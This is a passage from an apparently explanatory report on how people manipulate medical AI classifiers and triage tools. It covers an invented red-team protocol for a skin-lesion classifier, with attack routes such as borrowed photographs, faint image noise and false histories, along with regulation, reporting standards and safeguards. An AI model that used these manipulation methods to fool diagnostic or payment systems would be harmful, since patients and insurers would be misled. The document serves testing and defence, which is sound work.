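Pr[ *h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*)) ].

Here *h*(*x*) is the correct decision for a person's true features *x*, and Δ(*x*) is what that person reports after deciding which changes are worth making. The correct decision still depends on the true features, so falsely reporting chest pain does not make a healthy person an urgent case.

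This can reverse a ranking. In the earlier triage example, the lower cut-off leads to more correct decisions if everyone answers honestly, but the higher one does if everyone exaggerates when it benefits them. Real patients will fall between these extremes, so evaluators should report results for several proportions of people who exaggerate. The costs of exaggerating are also uncertain, but rough estimates can still help. In an experiment on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues found that a classifier designed to account for gaming beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were inaccurate.

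Before its launch, a triage service could measure how patients would adapt their answers to get an appointment. It would recruit volunteers, assign each a medical history with a known level of urgency, and pay them for obtaining an appointment. In the first round they would answer honestly. They would then see the decisions, exchange advice and try again, repeating this until the results stopped changing much. The payment has to be close to the value of a real appointment, since volunteers with too little at stake will give up sooner than patients would.

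Patients can keep adapting their reports after the launch, so the service should keep checking for manipulation. If the cut-off is 6, a growing number of patients scoring exactly 6 would be a warning sign. Some of them may have learnt to describe real symptoms better, so the service should compare a random sample of reports with examinations or test results before accusing anyone.

### An example protocol for a skin-lesion classifier

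In a hypothetical example, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels it suspicious. The clinic submits a photograph and answers a short questionnaire, and an employee of the insurer reviews suspicious results before payment. All figures below are invented.

| Step | Entry in the protocol |
|---|---|
| Decision and who gains | The insurer pays for a removal, so the clinic gains when a harmless mole counts as suspicious |
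| Threat model | Staff control the camera, the file and the questionnaire. They know the classifier's general design and see its verdicts, but lack its parameters. They may submit each mole 20 times |
| Plausible alterations | New photographs of the same mole, a photograph of another patient's mole, faint noise of up to 2% of the brightness range, or false answers about growth and bleeding |
| Workflow | Camera app, digital signature, identity check, compression, classifier and human reviewer |
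| Harm | A needless removal counts as 1 and a missed melanoma as 50 |
| Clinicians | Ten dermatologists judge the altered cases without seeing the classifier's verdict |

The test uses 300 volunteers whose moles did not change during a year of observation, so that the team can photograph the moles again. It also includes archived photographs of 100 melanomas, which the team leaves unaltered to check that the defences do not make the system miss cancers. The team practises on a separate group of moles and knows how every defence works. It runs the test on a copy of the system so that no altered image enters a patient's record.

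Suppose the classifier correctly clears 270 of the 300 harmless moles before any manipulation. The next table shows how many of those 270 the team gets the classifier to label as suspicious, and how many of these also pass the other checks and the reviewer.

| Alteration | Misleads the classifier | Passes the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same mole | 54 | 48 |
| Photograph of another patient's mole | 255 | 90 |
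| Faint noise | 120 | 12 |
| False answers | 36 | 33 |
| At least one of the four | 268 | 140 |

In the whole workflow, new photographs succeed four times as often as faint noise, because the signature stops most of the noise. A test of the classifier alone would suggest that noise is the bigger threat. The overall attack success rate is 140 of 270, or 52%. This is somewhat pessimistic, because the clinic would need to know which alteration will work best on each mole.

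To score harm, the insurer has to estimate how many cases of each kind it will receive. Suppose that 10,000 claims a year include 500 attempted manipulations and 300 melanomas. If 52% of the manipulations succeeded, they would lead to 260 needless removals. A stricter cut-off might halve that number but miss another 2% of the melanomas, or six cases. If a needless removal counts as one unit of harm and a missed melanoma as 50, the stricter cut-off would prevent 130 units and cause 300, so the insurer should improve the identity check instead.

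Each dermatologist judges 600 submissions, of which 30 are altered, so together they see one altered version of each of the 300 moles. Few submissions are altered because people who expect many fakes behave differently from people at work. The team prepares a separate set of manipulations meant to deceive dermatologists, such as a convincing false history.

The insurer repeats the test whenever it updates the classifier or changes a defence. The team learns about the change beforehand and may design new attacks, because the old ones would test only whether the insurer has fixed known weaknesses.

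## What regulators and reporting standards ask, and how to decide on deployment

The insurer in the skin-lesion example tests its classifier voluntarily. As of October 2026, no rule in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom explicitly requires a developer to measure how often diagnostic AI makes mistakes when someone manipulates its inputs. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest. It mentions adversarial examples but will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

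| Text | Status | How far it covers manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US statute on connected devices (section 524B) | Binding | Requires reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, without naming adversarial examples |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final, not binding | Concerns the security of devices in general |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Still a draft in May 2026 | Names attacks on models among the threats |
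| EU device regulations | Binding | Require security measures, but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" |
| UK device regulations | Binding | Do not mention adversarial examples |

### The United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To sell one, a developer must show how they will find and fix security weaknesses, and must give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends how to design and label such devices and what to document, but the agency says its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities" (quoted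 by the law firm Knobbe Martens).

A hospital's network can be secure while the classifier running on it remains easy to mislead. Security testers often send a device malformed data to see whether it crashes or reveals information. An X-ray with faint noise added is a valid file, so a device could pass that test and still misread the X-ray. A developer could also argue that submitting a borrowed photograph or a false medical history has nothing to do with cybersecurity, because nobody has broken into anything.

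The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses deliberate manipulation more directly. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes 67 pages of recommendations that cover a product's whole life. The draft lists data poisoning and model evasion (attacks with adversarial examples) among the threats developers should consider. The FDA put the draft on a list of guidance to finalise, but Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still called it a draft in May 2026. A final version would not be binding either.

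### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must also be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

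Developers will have to test for this, but Article 15 of the Act does not prescribe an attack, a number of attempts or a pass mark. In non-binding guidance, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) explains that developers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and must validate the systems' robustness and cybersecurity.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the Act allows some risk to remain, since nobody can anticipate every attack, provided the risk is acceptable given the system's purpose and the state of the art. They note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but only "resilient" to attacks, which they think implies a slightly lower duty for attacks because developers have less control over them. This priority is questionable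 for diagnostic AI, since ordinary accuracy tests already reveal much of the harm from accidental faults but hardly any of the harm from attacks.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply. It clearly covers a hacker who alters scans in a hospital's archive. It fits the dishonest dermatologist less well, because the insurer has authorised him to submit photographs. Nor does it easily fit a patient who lies to a triage chatbot, because the patient is using it in the ordinary way. One could argue that the Act covers these cases anyway, since the later sentence about inputs designed to cause mistakes does not specify who designs them, and the rules on risk management also cover foreseeable misuse. Until a court or a standard settles the question, a developer could plausibly test only against outsiders and miss the people with the best access.

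Nolte and colleagues suggest deciding whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. Vulnerability to faint noise on a photograph would probably qualify. A false history would mislead a fixed questionnaire just as easily, so that vulnerability would not be AI-specific, even though a false history may be the easiest way to manipulate a chatbot.

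A developer free to choose the measure of robustness could also make a worse system look more robust. According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers often judge robustness by the gap between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on altered ones, with a smaller gap counting as better. By this measure, system B in the earlier comparison of two invented systems beats system A, although A gives more correct diagnoses both with and without manipulation.

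Even after 2028, Article 15 will cover only diagnostic systems that need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. Most software in the lowest risk class needs no such assessment. MDCG also excludes devices that a hospital makes for its own use under an existing exemption, so a hospital that built its own classifier could fall outside the article.

Many older products will be exempt as well. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for medical devices by a year. A system already on the market on 2 August 2028 must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vara's autonomous mammography mode might therefore stay exempt for years if its design hardly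 changes.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's device regulations date from 2002. In 2021 the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include sound security practices and testing under clinically relevant conditions. They are not binding, and a developer could follow both of these without testing any manipulated inputs.

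### What the reporting guidelines cover

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adapts the STARD 2015 checklist for AI and presents the result as a minimum set of criteria. The adapted checklist has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline.

The first item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* calls for "at least one measure of accuracy within title or abstract". A study can meet this by reporting only its average accuracy on cases that nobody has manipulated. The third item calls for the intended use of the test and its "integration into an existing or new workflow". If a positive result triggers a payment, researchers could mention that here to show readers that someone might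 have a reason to manipulate the result.

Three other guidelines cover different kinds of study. TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models, calls for performance measures, including results for important subgroups. Under CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, researchers should describe any analysis of the system's errors or justify its absence. Under DECIDE-AI, for early studies in live care, they should report significant errors and malfunctions. Researchers could include results under manipulation in any of these items, but a study without such results could still satisfy the items.

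A guideline of this kind could recommend that researchers state whether they tested manipulated inputs and under which threat model, though it cannot make them run a test they had not planned. Researchers who ran no such test could say so in one sentence, and readers would no longer have to guess whether a high accuracy figure includes manipulated inputs.

### The dispute over mandatory testing

Finlayson and colleagues suggested in *Science* that regulators should assess medical machine learning for resilience to attacks. One argument for making this compulsory is that buyers cannot easily judge resilience themselves. Hospitals eventually notice software that often misses tumours, but a successful manipulation can look like an ordinary mistake, and it may harm an insurer or a patient rather than the hospital. A developer therefore loses few sales by skipping the test. The European Commission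 used a similar argument for Article 15 as a whole. Nolte and colleagues report that it accepted that companies already have to make products that work, but wanted binding requirements so that substandard products would improve.

The most obvious objection to the full test is its cost. At one minute per submission, the dermatologists in the skin-lesion protocol would need 100 hours in total, on top of the year spent observing volunteers. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one. Automated audits like Eniolade's are far cheaper, but they only carry out prescribed attacks. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring the full test only where a diagnosis leads directly to a decision that somebody would pay to influence.

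The objection that test methods are unsettled is harder to answer. The Commission originally requested technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and the Omnibus gives their delay as one reason for postponing the duties. Developers could also tailor their defences to the particular attacks in a fixed test. Past defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which suggests that passing such a test would mean little. This is a good reason not to set a single pass mark yet. It is a weaker reason against requiring developers to let an independent team attack the system and to report the results, because successful attacks would still reveal weaknesses, even if a good result showed little.

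Publishing results might also help manipulators. A report that a classifier accepts photographs taken from a certain angle comes close to explaining how to fool it. But hospitals need to know about the weakness to guard against it, and the AI Act already requires instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that testing has validated. A workable compromise would be to publish the threat model and the success rates, and give the details of successful attacks only to regulators and to the hospitals that need them.

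Delaying deployment harms patients if the software is better than the care it would replace. By the earlier estimate for rare manipulation, a six-month delay at a service with 20,000 patients a year would cause about 390 additional errors. A hospital could avoid many of these errors by using the software as an adviser while testing for autonomous use continues.

European companies and campaigners disagreed in 2026 over whether the AI Act's duties should apply directly to medical devices. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, wanted companies to meet those duties through the existing device regulations instead of under two sets of rules. Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that this would leave devices labelled "high-risk" but with no meaningful obligations. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, disagreed because the same requirements would have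 moved into the device regulations. The campaigners' concern about timing was reasonable, since the change would have depended on later legislation. Parliament and Council kept the duties in the AI Act, but Team-NB warns that there may not be enough time to appoint the organisations that will check compliance.

On balance, the case for compulsory testing is strong for systems that act without review, or that trigger a payment or prescription. For purely advisory software, a duty to disclose whether anyone has tested it would bring much of the benefit with less delay.

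### From test results to conditions of use

A hospital or insurer that knows how a system fails can often restrict its use instead of rejecting it. The most effective restriction is usually to make sure that the system's output alone doesn't decide anything valuable. If a test shows that patients can easily talk a chatbot into prescribing a sedative, the service could let it renew other drugs and send requests for sedatives to a doctor. Patients would then have much less to gain from lying to it.

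Requiring corroborating evidence makes manipulation less likely to succeed. An insurer does not need such evidence for every claim. Suppose that a fraud succeeds with probability *s*, and that it pays only if it succeeds more often than the break-even rate *t* described by Samsinger and colleagues. If the insurer checks a random share *a* of the approvals against laboratory results that the clinic does not control, and every check exposes a false claim, fraud stops paying when

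*s*(1 − *a*) < *t*, or equivalently *a* > 1 − *t*/*s*.

In the skin-lesion test, 52% of manipulations passed the whole workflow. Using the costs from the earlier fraud example, *t* is about 37%, so checking 30% of approvals would be enough to make the average attempt unprofitable. If laboratory results sometimes fail to expose a false claim, or the penalty is smaller than assumed, the insurer has to check more approvals.

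Limits on repeated attempts work best against manipulations that succeed by trial and error. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, a limit of three keeps the total chance below 6%. The limit should apply to the patient or the mole rather than the account, since anyone can open a second one. Honest patients also submit blurred photographs, so a third failure should lead to an appointment with a clinician rather than a refusal.

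After deployment, the operator should watch for changes in the inputs and outputs. Suppose a clinic submits 200 photographs a month and the classifier usually labels about 20 suspicious. Chance alone would typically change that number by about four. A month with 40 suspicious results would need an explanation, which might be fraud or a new camera. Two false results among 20 genuine ones would not stand out. Monitoring can therefore reveal large-scale manipulation, but it offers little protection against a patient who needs one false certificate.

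Investigating a suspicious result requires a record of what the system received. MDCG notes that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. A useful log would include the original input or its hash, the model version, the output and the number of earlier attempts. Hospitals should report confirmed manipulations to the developer as well as the regulator, because a method that worked on one copy of a model may work on all the others.

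An update can remove a weakness or introduce a new one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a developer describes, before authorisation, how it intends to modify an AI device and assess each change. Such a plan could include testing with newly designed attacks before every update.

### One model in two uses

Suppose two organisations use the same skin-lesion classifier, and manipulated photographs mislead it half the time. A hospital uses it to advise dermatologists, who examine each patient in person. An insurer uses it to approve payment for removing moles, and nobody reviews the approvals. The figures in the table are invented and cover one year.

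| | Advisory reading | Automatic approval of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Who takes the photograph | Hospital staff with nothing to gain | The clinic that receives the payment |
| Attempted manipulations | 10 | 500 |
| Attempts that mislead the classifier | 5 | 250 |
| Errors the dermatologist corrects | 3 | None |
| Wrong decisions caused by manipulation | 2 | 250 |
| Benefit of using the classifier | 20 more melanomas found | $100,000 saved in staff time |

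The hospital should probably keep the classifier. Without it, dermatologists would avoid two wrong decisions but miss 20 more melanomas. Even if both wrong decisions were missed melanomas, patients as a group would be better off with the classifier.

At $1,000 per false claim, the insurer loses $250,000 to manipulation and saves only $100,000 from the arrangement, and 250 people have an operation they do not need. The arrangement would break even at 200 attempts a year, or 2% of claims, but the needless operations are a reason to end it at a much lower rate. Random laboratory checks might make it acceptable if they deterred most of the fraud and cost less than the staff time saved.

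The classifier is equally easy to mislead in both places, but the uses differ in how many people have a reason to try, who controls the camera, and whether a doctor can still correct the result. Neither the model's accuracy nor its attack success rate measures these differences.

Regulation does not follow these differences closely. Whether device law applies depends largely on whether the developer intends the software for a medical purpose, so software that only approves payments may not be a medical device. The AI Act separately lists some uses as high-risk, including emergency triage and health insurance pricing, with duties from December 2027. The list does not include a private insurer's approval of individual claims, so the use with 250 wrong decisions could face lighter rules than the use with two.

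An advisory system can also come to influence payment without any change to the software. If the insurer began accepting the hospital's classifier reports as proof that surgery was necessary, the hospital would gain from suspicious results, and its staff could manipulate those results because they take the photographs. The estimate of ten attempts a year would no longer be sound. A hospital that approves a system for advice should therefore record that purpose and repeat the assessment when anyone starts to use the output for another decision.
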